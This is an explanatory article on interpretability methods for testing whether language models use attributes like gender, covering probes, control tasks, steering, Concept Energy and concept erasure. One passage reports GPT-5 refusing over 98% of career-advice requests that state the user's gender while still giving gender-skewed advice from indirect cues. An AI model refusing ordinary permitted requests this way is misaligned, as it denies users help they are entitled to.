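# Do language models use human-defined attributes in their internal computations?

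## What it means for a model to use an attribute

Interpretability research studies how a large language model, a neural network that predicts how a text continues, computes its predictions. Much of this research starts from properties that people have picked beforehand, such as the gender of a person or the grammatical number of a noun. Researchers label sentences with the property, look for a trace of it inside the model, and often find one. Finding a trace doesn't show that the model uses it, and "use" can mean several different things.

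A model completes the prompt "Mary is nice, isn't" with "she". *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026), a benchmark of gender-related predictions, lists this prompt next to "The sister is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't". The expected word is "she" in all three, but for different reasons. Veloso and Schütze call the gender of "sister" factual because being female is part of the word's meaning, and that of "nurse" stereotypical because the word is only associated with women. Names fit neither category well. Veloso and Schütze count them as factual, but acknowledge that guessing a gender from a name can be inaccurate.

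A language model could get from "Mary" to "she" in two steps, with one part of the network computing that Mary is female and a later part using that to produce "she". It could also skip the intermediate step. "She" follows "Mary" very often in ordinary text, so the model may have learned that link directly, with separate links for Anna and Fatima. Both routes give the same completion, and a model may use both at once. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines a parallel case, in which the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could first identify Texas, or go directly from Dallas to Austin. The paper concludes that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does both.

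### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. The numbers the model computes at each layer are its activations.

Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one text position to another, which is how anything about Mary can reach the position where the model predicts the pronoun. MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") transform the information at a single position. Both add their output to a running vector at each position, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

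$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after that layer. The model converts the final vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. So if some early layer computes "female" and a later one needs it, the result has to travel through these vectors.

It need not occupy any single number in them. Nothing in the architecture singles out the individual axes of the residual stream, so researchers look for directions instead: a direction $v$ is an axis at any angle in the space of activations, and the product $v \cdot h$ measures how far an activation $h$ extends along it. A subspace is a small set of such axes. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions. Gender supplied the classic example, from word vectors that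 predate today's models:

$$\mathrm{emb}(\text{queen}) \approx \mathrm{emb}(\text{king}) + v_{\text{male}\to\text{female}}$$

Here emb(queen) is the vector for the word "queen", and adding one fixed gender vector to "king" lands close to it.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that people mean different things by the hypothesis. The strong form is that every feature a network uses is a linear direction. Counterexamples include models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is that some features are linear, which is hard to refute. A third formulation has three parts: all word pairs that differ in a concept share a subspace, a linear classifier can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. A proof connects these parts, but only for the model's last layer. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis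 Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. Even where the hypothesis holds for gender, it gives researchers a way to measure and alter the model's representation of gender, but leaves open what the later layers do with that direction when no one intervenes.

### Attributes and model features

An attribute is a property whose labels people chose before looking inside the model. For example, a researcher might label "Mary" as "female". A model feature is a variable that the model's later computations take as input, whether or not anyone has a word for it. An attribute may match a model feature, but this isn't guaranteed.

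The literature often calls both of them "features". Barez and colleagues reserve the word for internal structures that correspond to a human-interpretable concept. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, instead define features as the network's basic units, which need not match any human concept. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, comes closest to the distinction needed here by contrasting features of the activations with features of the model. Features of the activations help describe statistical patterns in the activations, some of which the model may not use, while features of the model are the ones its computations run on. To identify features of the model, the post suggests breaking the activations up in whichever way makes the causal graph of the whole model simplest, with the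 fewest connections between parts. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) addresses the same distinction through the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training, and describes each piece of the weights by what it reads from the activations and what it writes back.

One popular tool looks for model features without any human labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller-purpose network that a researcher trains on a large collection of activations from one place in the model. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, with one entry for each direction in a large dictionary. Its decoder $D$ then rebuilds $h$ as a weighted sum of those directions. Training minimises the average of

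$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values of the entries in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. This method assumes that models represent more features than their vectors have dimensions, with only a few active at a time. If so, a sparse description might recover the individual features.

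Each dictionary entry is an SAE feature, which people name after training based on the texts that activate it most. The training objective contains no term for what later layers do with $h$, so an SAE feature that activates on women's names is only a candidate for a model feature until further tests show whether it is one.

### Five claims

The statement that a model "uses gender" can mean five different things. The table lists each meaning for the Mary prompt, with the result that would support it and the result that would count against it.

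| Claim | Counts as a yes | Counts as a no |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute is decodable | A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, predicts the gender label for sentences it has not seen | Probes of the chosen kind do no better than guessing |
| The output depends on it | Taking the gender information out moves "she" and "he" towards equal odds | The preference for "she" stays where it was |
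| Setting it to a new value changes the output as predicted | Writing "male" in place of "female" produces "he" | The output stays put, or goes somewhere the hypothesis did not predict |
| A researcher can change it alone | The pronoun flips while everything else about Mary stays the same | Her name, age or nationality changes too |
| It is one of the model's own variables | Later components read this quantity, wherever the attribute matters to the task | They read something narrower, broader or merely correlated |

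Decodability is the easiest to establish, because a probe can learn a distinction that the model never makes. The activations at "Mary" have to identify the name somehow. Given enough labelled names, a probe may learn to sort them into women's and men's, even if the model goes straight from "Mary" to "she" without sorting them. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a strong assumption behind much probing work, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. The "Mary" example casts doubt on the "if" part, that a model represents any property a probe can consistently predict.

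Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, has a good analogy. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets, and also about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone finding their way around the city relies only on the streets. The information in question is mutual information,

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

or how much the uncertainty $H$ about the label $Z$ falls once the activation $h$ is known. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that a successful probe guarantees a minimum amount of it. The formula has no place for what the rest of the network does.

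A researcher can test whether the output depends on gender by removing the gender information and checking how the prediction changes. The kind of change matters as much as its size. Harding gives a similar example using grammatical number. After "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a much higher probability than "are". Removing the number information should make the two verbs closer to equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, which is also singular, its performance on the task has dropped, but that is no evidence that it was using number. Likewise, if "Mary is nice, isn't" now continues with "it", the edit has probably disrupted something other than gender.

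Even if the edit makes "she" and "he" equally likely, the model may still have no gender setting that can be switched. If the model uses the direct route, the edit may have blurred the traits that identify the name Mary and so weakened the name's learned link to "she". Writing "male" into the same place would then have no useful effect, because no later component turns "male" into "he".

The usual way to write in a new value is an interchange intervention, in which researchers run the model on "John is nice, isn't", save part of its activations, and paste them into the Mary run. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains the reasoning. A researcher writes down a small causal model, here name → gender → pronoun, and matches its gender variable to some part of the network. If swapping that part always has the same effect as swapping gender in the small model, the small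 model is an exact abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the formal theory, which also covers variables spread over many neurons. A model's mistakes are also good test cases. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy, and if a model follows "Andrea from Florence is nice, isn't" with "she" because it has the gender wrong, correcting the gender should correct the pronoun.

Now suppose the researcher replaces Mary's entire vector with John's. The model answers "he", as predicted. But a model that only linked names directly to pronouns would also answer "he", because the swap replaced the whole name. The result therefore doesn't show that the researcher can change gender alone, which is a separate claim. For that, Harding requires that probes for every other property give about the same predictions before and after the edit, and concedes that this is demanding. *RAVEL* (2024),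 a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores them partly on this kind of isolation.

Even a clean, isolated edit doesn't show that the model uses the attribute as the researcher defined it. The model might instead track something like "goes with *she*", which covers Mary and the sister but also, in older writing, ships and countries. A test set of sentences about people couldn't distinguish this from "female". Or the model might have separate features for first names, family words and pronouns, which the researcher's edit happens to change together. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* also warns that an edit to a subspace can have the intended effect on the output and still create an illusion about how the model works. Better evidence for a shared gender variable would be that "Mary", "sister" and "woman" all set its value, and that the model uses it to produce "she", "her" and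 "mother".

A claim in the table can be true even when one above it is false. If a model stored gender in a curved arrangement, a linear probe could miss it even though the output depended on it completely. Setting an attribute can also change the output when removing it does not. If "female" is erased, the direct link from "Mary" still produces "she", but a strong push towards "male" may override that link and produce "he". And gender could be a genuine model feature that no one can change alone, because it shares its directions with other features and any edit to it changes them too.

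Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a given model, location inside it, definition of the feature and dataset. A claim about use must specify all of these and the task. For example, a model might use a gender variable to complete "Mary is a" with "mother" but complete "Mary is nice, isn't" with "she" from the name alone.

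## Reading an attribute from a model's activations

To find out whether an attribute is decodable, researchers train a probe. They run the model on sentences with known labels, save the activations at one layer and one text position, and fit the probe to predict each label from the saved vector. The model itself stays as it was. For two labels, a linear probe computes

$$p(\text{female} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

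where $h$ is the activation, $w$ holds one weight for each entry of $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The result is a direction, $w$, and the probe sorts sentences by how far their activations extend along it.

Besides being simple, linear probes have the advantage that a later layer could read whatever they can read, because attention heads and MLP layers also start by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. A probe's success doesn't show that any layer reads that information.

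Accuracy is the share of unseen sentences that the probe labels correctly. Many papers instead report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen "female" sentence higher than a randomly chosen "male" one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, whatever cutoff score separates the two labels.

### Probes that memorise

Suppose a researcher has 200 names with fifty sentences each, and trains a gender probe on forty of each name's sentences. The probe gets 98% of the remaining sentences right. The researcher then flips a coin for every name, labels all of that name's sentences "heads" or "tails", and trains a second probe on those labels. It gets 95% right. The model can't have computed the result of a coin flip that happened after its training, so the second probe must have learned each name's label separately, and the first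 probe may have done the same.

This is easy when the vectors are long. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a linear probe can fit any two-way labelling of up to $d+1$ points, unless the points line up in special ways. Activations often have thousands of dimensions, so a probe can easily fit any two-way labelling of 200 names, as long as each name's vectors stay close together from sentence to sentence.

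Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned the coin flip into a standard check. Their control task gives every word a random label, which it keeps in every context, and they define

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}$$

In the example above, selectivity is only 3 points. Hewitt and Liang applied the check to parts of speech (45 labels) in ELMo, a language model that predates today's transformers:

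| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were about equally accurate on the real labels. The large probe memorised far more of the random labels than the linear probe, though even the linear probe got 71% of them right. The check also changed a comparison between two layers of ELMo. Probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead came from probes recognising individual words, which are easier to identify there.

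*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because a control task barely resembles language. Each word has one label whatever the context, and a lookup table with no learned weights can solve the task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Accuracy on those labels dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one, so the activations contribute as well. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, work out conditions under which a comparison with substitute labels isolates what the model learned. Roughly, the substitutes must be at least as easy to predict as the real labels.

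A simpler defence is to test the probe only on words absent from its training data, so that memorised labels don't help. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, does this. If a gender probe trained on names like Mary and John also classifies Fatima and Ahmed correctly, it is detecting something that women's names share.

The probe may still be detecting "goes with *she*" rather than gender, because names that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar activations. It may also be relying on the rest of the sentence. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, measured how much such correlates can contribute. They took Spanish sentences and changed only the grammatical gender of a noun and the words that have to agree with it. For example, a sentence about a woman giving birth to six babies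 became one about a man doing so. Probes that had predicted gender from whole sentences with over 90% accuracy were only about 60% accurate once the data included the altered sentences.

### Information the task does not need

Even when a probe has found the right property, the model may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this by training small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks on a mixture of tenses and others on the same amount of data with every sentence in the past tense, so that tense was no help to the second group.

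Ravichander and colleagues then probed both groups for tense, using ordinary sentences and test words that the probe had not seen. For one typical design, the probe scored 82.9% on the network trained with mixed tenses and 82.8% on the one trained without them. Guessing would score 50%. Results were similar for the grammatical number of subjects and objects.

Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the networks started from random vectors instead, the two tense scores fell to 63.8% and 63.1%, still above chance and still about equal. In an artificial version of the experiment, networks compared the first letters of two strings made of *a* and *b*, and the researchers inserted a *c* into half the strings at random. A probe could detect which strings contained the *c* well above chance, although the *c*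 had nothing to do with the task. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

These networks had one narrow task, whereas a large language model predicts all kinds of text. Gender helps with some of that text, so it is unlikely to be as useless to the model as tense was to these networks. But Ravichander and colleagues' result still applies to any particular prediction. A probe that reads "female" at "Mary" doesn't show whether the model used that information to produce "she" or uses it only for other sentences.

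### Reading who the user is

Recent probing work has begun to examine what models infer about their users. A chatbot that infers a user's gender or race and tailors its advice accordingly could treat people unequally without anyone noticing. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) presents one of the most detailed cases that models infer such attributes and tailor their advice to them.

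Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied four open models: Magistral (24 billion parameters), GPT-OSS (20 billion), Qwen3 (14 billion) and OLMo2 (1 billion). The training data for their probes contained 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which a user states their gender, race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor). The dialogues also mention somebody else with different attributes, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so that the probe has to learn to distinguish the user's attributes from the other person's. They translated a quarter of the prompts into ten other languages. They then trained a linear probe for each attribute at every layer, using the activations at the last token of the prompt, and kept the layer that worked best.

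The AUC exceeded 0.98 for all three attributes in the three largest models and 0.92 in OLMo2. Scores stayed high when users only implied their gender, with phrases like "as a father", and fell only slightly over five or more further turns of conversation.

A probe can be expected to score high when the prompt contains the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore proposes comparing every probe's score with a floor, the score of a classifier that sees only the wording of the input. Some earlier probes that read a user's gender from Llama-2-Chat had a published accuracy of 0.94, while a classifier that counted words and short letter sequences scored 0.92. Garg points out that the published scores can't establish that the model represents the user, because the conversations were written to give the attribute away, but that the model may still have such a representation.

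Bouchaud and Ramaciotti got stronger evidence by applying the same probes to prompts that state no attribute. Users in these prompts introduced themselves by name, using fifty common first names for each gender and fifty common surnames each for Black and White Americans. In Magistral, the probes predicted the usual gender of a first name with an AUC of 0.989 and the usual race of a surname with an AUC of 0.984. A classifier that had only learned phrases like "I'm a woman" would have little basis for telling Connor from Molly. Garg found a similar contrast in probes for whether a statement is true. After training on comparisons of numbers, the wording-only classifier was at chance on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes reached 0.97.

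Results were similar for occupations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the probe's gender scores for fifty jobs with the share of US workers in each job who are women. The rank correlation was 0.866 in Qwen3, 0.823 in GPT-OSS and 0.785 in Magistral. Class scores correlated less strongly with hourly wages, at 0.396 to 0.701. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also scored 59 foods, sports, vehicles and other items that American survey participants had placed on the same scales. In GPT-OSS, the scores matched the participants' ordering for about 80% of item pairs on gender and race, and 68% on class.

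OLMo2's training text is public, so researchers could search it for the source of these associations. The share of women among the people doing each job in that text correlated at 0.795 with the probe's gender score. This is consistent with the model inferring "this user is probably a woman" from "I'm a nurse", but also with the model inferring nothing about the user and the activations for "nurse" resembling those for "woman" because the two words appear in similar contexts.

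Such probes can be much less accurate on real conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts with explicit cues about the user and tested them on real conversations. They scored the probes against the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. Across 13 attributes and three models, the probes' F1 score, a measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.98–0.99 on prompts similar to the training prompts to 0.39–0.43 on the conversations. Probes trained on real conversations scored about 0.7. Names in short artificial prompts are a much easier test than real conversations, so the transfer to names may not extend to ordinary chat.

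In *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), probes for direct and indirect mentions of race picked out sets of neurons that only partly overlapped. The probe for indirect signs that a patient was White pointed towards Russia, because Russian was the most frequent language among the White patients in the dataset. Although its label was race, the probe had largely learned this pattern in the sample.

Models also seem much less sure about race when someone asks them directly. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), GPT-5.2 identified 99.3% of Black users who stated their race, but only 8.6–35.6% of those whose prompts gave just a name. The study that found an AUC of 0.984 for surnames used a different model, but both results could hold for a single model, because AUC measures only how well the model ranks users. If a model gave users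 with certain surnames a 30% chance of being Black and everyone else 5%, the AUC would be 1, but the model's best guess would never be "Black".

### From the probe to the answer

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that these representations are decodable and also "actively shape" what models recommend. Their evidence is a steering test and a set of recommendations.

In the steering test, the researchers added a multiple of the probe's direction $v$ to the residual stream, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, and asked the model to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, whether the user's name was Luna or Max, and whether the user lived in the South Bronx or Manhattan. They collected 100 answers at each strength $\alpha$. As the strength increased, the answers shifted steadily from one option to the other, and steering in the opposite direction reversed the effect.

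This is evidence that setting an attribute changes the output as predicted, at least for these questions, and that later layers respond to a shift along the probe's direction. But the questions come close to asking for the attribute itself, and the artificial shift may be larger than any in a normal run. The best direction for reading an attribute is also often not the best one for steering it, so success or failure in steering with a probe's direction is an imperfect guide to what the model normally relies on.

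The recommendations came from a separate experiment, in which the model had to choose between a stereotypically male job and a stereotypically female job for the user, across 200 such pairs. In one condition, users stated their gender. In another, the system prompt mentioned a sport the user practised, as if the chatbot remembered it from an earlier conversation. GPT-5 recommended the stereotypically male job 82.7% of the time with male-associated sports and 62.5% with female-associated sports. It refused over 98% of requests that stated the user's gender, but answered when given only the sport. GPT-OSS recommended the stereotypically male job to 68.1% of users who said they were male and 61.8% of those who said they were female. In a further test, GPT-OSS suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names as to users with male-sounding names.

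A sport that shifts both the probe's score and the career advice does not show that the first change caused the second. Two different structures would produce the same data:

$$\text{sport} \to \text{gender signal} \to \text{advice} \qquad\qquad \text{gender signal} \leftarrow \text{sport} \to \text{advice}$$

In the structure on the right, the model goes directly from boxing to the jobs that tend to appear near boxing in text, just as it might go directly from "Mary" to "she". The probe would still output "male", because boxing is also associated with men. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti chose the sports by their probe scores, so the gender signal and the sport vary together. Separating the two structures would require keeping the sport fixed, changing the gender signal, and checking whether the advice changes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran their steering test only on the three guessing questions,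 not on career advice.

The gap is wider for GPT-5, because outside researchers have no access to its activations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti say that the model encodes the user's gender and acts on it, but they observed only its behaviour. It declines to advise someone "as a woman" and gives different advice to people with different hobbies. That inconsistency matters for fairness whatever the mechanism. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti are more cautious in their discussion than in their abstract, and concede that the links they found between training data, representations and outputs "do not establish causation".

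Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, ran a test closer to the one that is missing. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, one sprinkled with hints about the user's race, gender or age and one neutral, and ended each with a request for five films. For each pair they took the difference between the two activations,

$$\Delta A = A_{\text{cued}} - A_{\text{neutral}}$$

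and compared its size with the change in the recommendations. The correlation reached 0.87 in the best case, for hints that the user was Asian. Gender was less consistent. For male hints, the correlation with the rise in male-associated films ranged from −0.16 in Mistral to 0.61 in Qwen3-8B.

Yan and colleagues then removed the average direction of this difference while the model was writing its answer. In some models and for some attributes, this suppressed the shift in recommendations, often more effectively than an instruction to ignore demographics. The output therefore depended on something the hints had added to the activations, but this may be broader than the attribute. An average over conversations with male hints contains whatever those hints have in common, including hobbies and slang. Removing one attribute's direction while leaving the others intact also worked only for certain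 models and attributes.

### Concept Energy

Most tests of whether a model uses an attribute involve intervening on the model, either by steering it or by erasing the attribute to see what the model can no longer do, as in amnesic probing. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar et al., 2026) offers a measure that needs no intervention, based on whether the model's next-word predictions are especially sensitive to changes along the directions a probe has found.

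The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and it is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Its gradient $g$ lists how fast the loss would change with each entry of the activation. If $U$ is the subspace spanned by the probe's directions, the share of the gradient that falls inside it is

$$\pi = \frac{\sum_i \lVert U^\top g_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert^2}$$

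summed over many text positions $i$. A random subspace with $k$ of the $d$ dimensions would capture $k/d$ on average, so Wang and colleagues compare the two on a logarithmic scale, and then subtract the same quantity for a probe trained on random labels:

$$\mathrm{OE} = \log_2 \frac{\pi}{k/d}, \qquad \text{Concept Energy} = \mathrm{OE}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{OE}_{\text{control}}$$

For example, a gender probe might use a single direction in activations of 2,048 dimensions. A random direction would capture 1/2,048 of the gradient. If the probe's direction captures eight times that share, its OE is 3. If the control probe's direction captures twice the random share, its OE is 1, and Concept Energy is 2. The loss is then four times as sensitive along the gender direction as along the control direction, which only helps to memorise words.

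Wang and colleagues tracked 12 attributes, not including gender, across 19 training checkpoints of two small open models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Five were statistics on how often words and word sequences occur, four were syntactic, such as part of speech, and three concerned meaning, such as whether a word names a person or a place. Concept Energy was positive in just over half of the measurements from the first 32 training steps. From step 64 on, it was positive in 87% of the measurements for Pythia-410M and 90% for Pythia-1B.

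Their main finding is that the first peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 attributes in Pythia-410M and 9 in Pythia-1B. This suggests that training acts on a set of directions before a probe can read the attribute well from them. But the order depends on which point on the energy curve is used. The point at which half the total Concept Energy had accumulated came before the steepest rise in decodability for only 4 of the 12 attributes in each model. In about 45% of layer and attribute combinations, the energy curve had several peaks, some of them long after decodability had levelled off.

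Word frequency, one of the attributes, also shows that an attribute can stay just as decodable while the model's behaviour changes. Early in training, a model's predictions roughly follow the overall frequency of words, whatever the context. Pythia-1B was closest to this pattern at step 128 and then moved away from it as it learned to use context. A probe could read word frequency from its activations just as well afterwards.

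Concept Energy comes closer than a probe score to measuring whether a model uses a concept, because it takes into account what the rest of the network does with the activations. But Wang and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence of use. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in any direction, including changes that real inputs never produce. The loss is also summed over ordinary text, so a high Concept Energy might come from predictions unrelated to the task being studied.

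Concept Energy also doesn't settle what the probe's directions mean. If a model maps "Mary" directly to "she", the direction that separates women's names from men's still helps to identify the name, so shifting the activations along it raises the loss. The gender direction would then have high Concept Energy even though the model has no gender variable. The control probe can't correct for this because its random labels depend on different distinctions between the names.

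## Removing an attribute and watching what changes

If a model needs gender to choose between "she" and "he", taking gender out of its activations should spoil the choice. Researchers use this reasoning to get from what a probe can read to what a model uses. It supports two different arguments, depending on the result. When the model's behaviour stays the same, the argument runs:

1. If the model relies on an attribute for a task, erasing the attribute changes how it does the task.
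2. Erasing the attribute changed nothing.
3. So the model doesn't rely on it.

When the behaviour changes, the conclusion needs a different starting premise:

1. If the model doesn't rely on an attribute for a task, erasing the attribute leaves the task as it was.
2. Erasing the attribute changed the model's behaviour.
3. So the model relies on it.

Both arguments are valid, so they can fail only if a premise is false. The no-change argument fails if the edit left some of the attribute behind, or if the model has another way to reach the answer, such as a direct link from "Mary" to "she". The change argument fails if the edit damaged something else that the task needs.

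### How to erase an attribute

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A researcher first trains a linear probe for gender, with weights $w$, and then removes from every activation $h$ its component along $w$:

$$h \leftarrow P_w h, \qquad P_w = I - \frac{w w^\top}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

Since $w \cdot P_w h = 0$, that probe now gives every activation the same score. The edited activations lie in its nullspace, the set of vectors that $w$ maps to zero. But a new probe can often still predict gender from another direction, so the researcher trains one on the edited activations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier beats always guessing the more common label. The full edit is the product of all the projections, $P_{w_m} \cdots P_{w_1} P_{w_0}$.

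Each round of INLP removes a dimension, along with whatever else the model stored there. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes removing only one direction, the difference between the average "female" vector and the average "male" one. This method, mean projection, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

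One projection can be enough because a linear classifier has nothing to learn once the two averages are equal. To see why, start with a classifier that ignores the activation and always outputs the best constant $b$. Giving it a small weight vector $w$ changes its average loss at the rate

$$\nabla_w\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w \cdot h + b,\, y)\big]\Big|_{w=0} = \sum_y \Pr(y)\, \ell'(b,y)\, \mu_y = \mu \sum_y \Pr(y)\, \ell'(b,y) = 0$$

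where $y$ is the label, $\mu_y$ is the average activation for that label and $\ell'$ is the slope of the loss. The second step replaces both averages with their common value $\mu$, and the last step holds because $b$ is already the best constant. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so a point with zero slope is a minimum and no choice of $w$ does better than ignoring the activation.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that the reverse also holds: if the averages differ, some linear classifier can learn from the difference. The paper also derives the gentlest edit that makes them equal, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE):

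$$r(h) = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{-1/2} (h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations' entries vary together. Read from right to left, the formula first centres the activation, then multiplies it by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which rescales the space so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. In that space, $P$ keeps only the component along the one direction that varies with the label. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ returns this component to the original space, where it is subtracted from the activation. Among affine edits (a linear map plus a constant) that make the averages equal, this one moves the activations least in average squared distance. The guarantee is exact only for the activations used to fit the edit.

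### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test whether a model uses a property. They studied BERT, an early transformer that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They erased one grammatical property from BERT's last layer with INLP, then checked how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and the unedited model was right 94% of the time.

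| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (e.g. subject, object) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
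| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read all six properties well above chance, but erasing phrase boundaries did no harm to the output. Across the six properties, how accurately probes could read a property had essentially no correlation with how much erasing it affected the output.

There are only six properties, and the size of the drop exactly follows the number of directions removed. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so an edit that removes 738 of them leaves little information for any task. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared each result with the effect of removing random directions. By this measure, dependency labels account for only about 5 points of an 87-point drop, compared with 44 points for the finer parts of speech. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, its accuracy was 4.7% whether they erased dependency labels or removed random directions.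 By their own rule, this is no evidence that BERT uses the labels.

As a further control, Elazar and colleagues restored the erased property by attaching the correct label to each edited activation and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the earlier drop. Accuracy recovered to 93% or more for every property except dependency labels, for which it reached only 74%. However, retraining can raise accuracy by itself, which weakens this evidence.

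The kinds of mistakes BERT made are more convincing. When the word was hidden, erasing information about the 12 parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on pronouns from 70% to 33%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT predicted words like "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a", as one would expect if it no longer had information about which class of word belonged there.

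BERT may still use phrase boundaries even though erasing them was harmless, because the edit was at the last layer, after nearly all of BERT's computation. Erasing them from middle layers, with the word hidden, reduced accuracy somewhat. Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removes. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

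INLP is a crude tool for this test. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares three erasers and finds that in two of three cases, random projections damaged the model more than INLP did. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE. Models edited with either one also recovered more of their accuracy when the correct labels were restored. The general conclusion from 2020 still holds, but the size of each drop depends heavily on the eraser.

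### What a linear eraser leaves behind

Better linear erasers still have a problem when attributes are correlated. Suppose the activations have just two entries, gender and profession. Gender $g$ is +1 for women and −1 for men, and profession $p$ is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. Half the people are women, 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons. The average activation is then (1, 0.6) for women and (−1, −0.6) for men, so the difference is (2, 1.2). Projecting it out leaves one number for each person:

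$$s = p - 0.6\,g$$

| Group | Share of everyone | $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 40% | 0.4 |
| Female surgeons | 10% | −1.6 |
| Male nurses | 10% | 1.6 |
| Male surgeons | 40% | −0.4 |

The average of $s$ is now zero for both women and men, so logistic regression learns nothing about gender from it. But the sign of $s$ still gives everyone's profession, and guessing "woman" whenever $s$ is positive is right 80% of the time. Logistic regression doesn't find this rule because it penalises errors more the further they are on the wrong side of the boundary. The people the rule gets wrong are a quarter as numerous as the rest but four times as far from zero, so the two effects cancel. A nonlinear classifier can recover gender perfectly, because the four groups have four different values of $s$.

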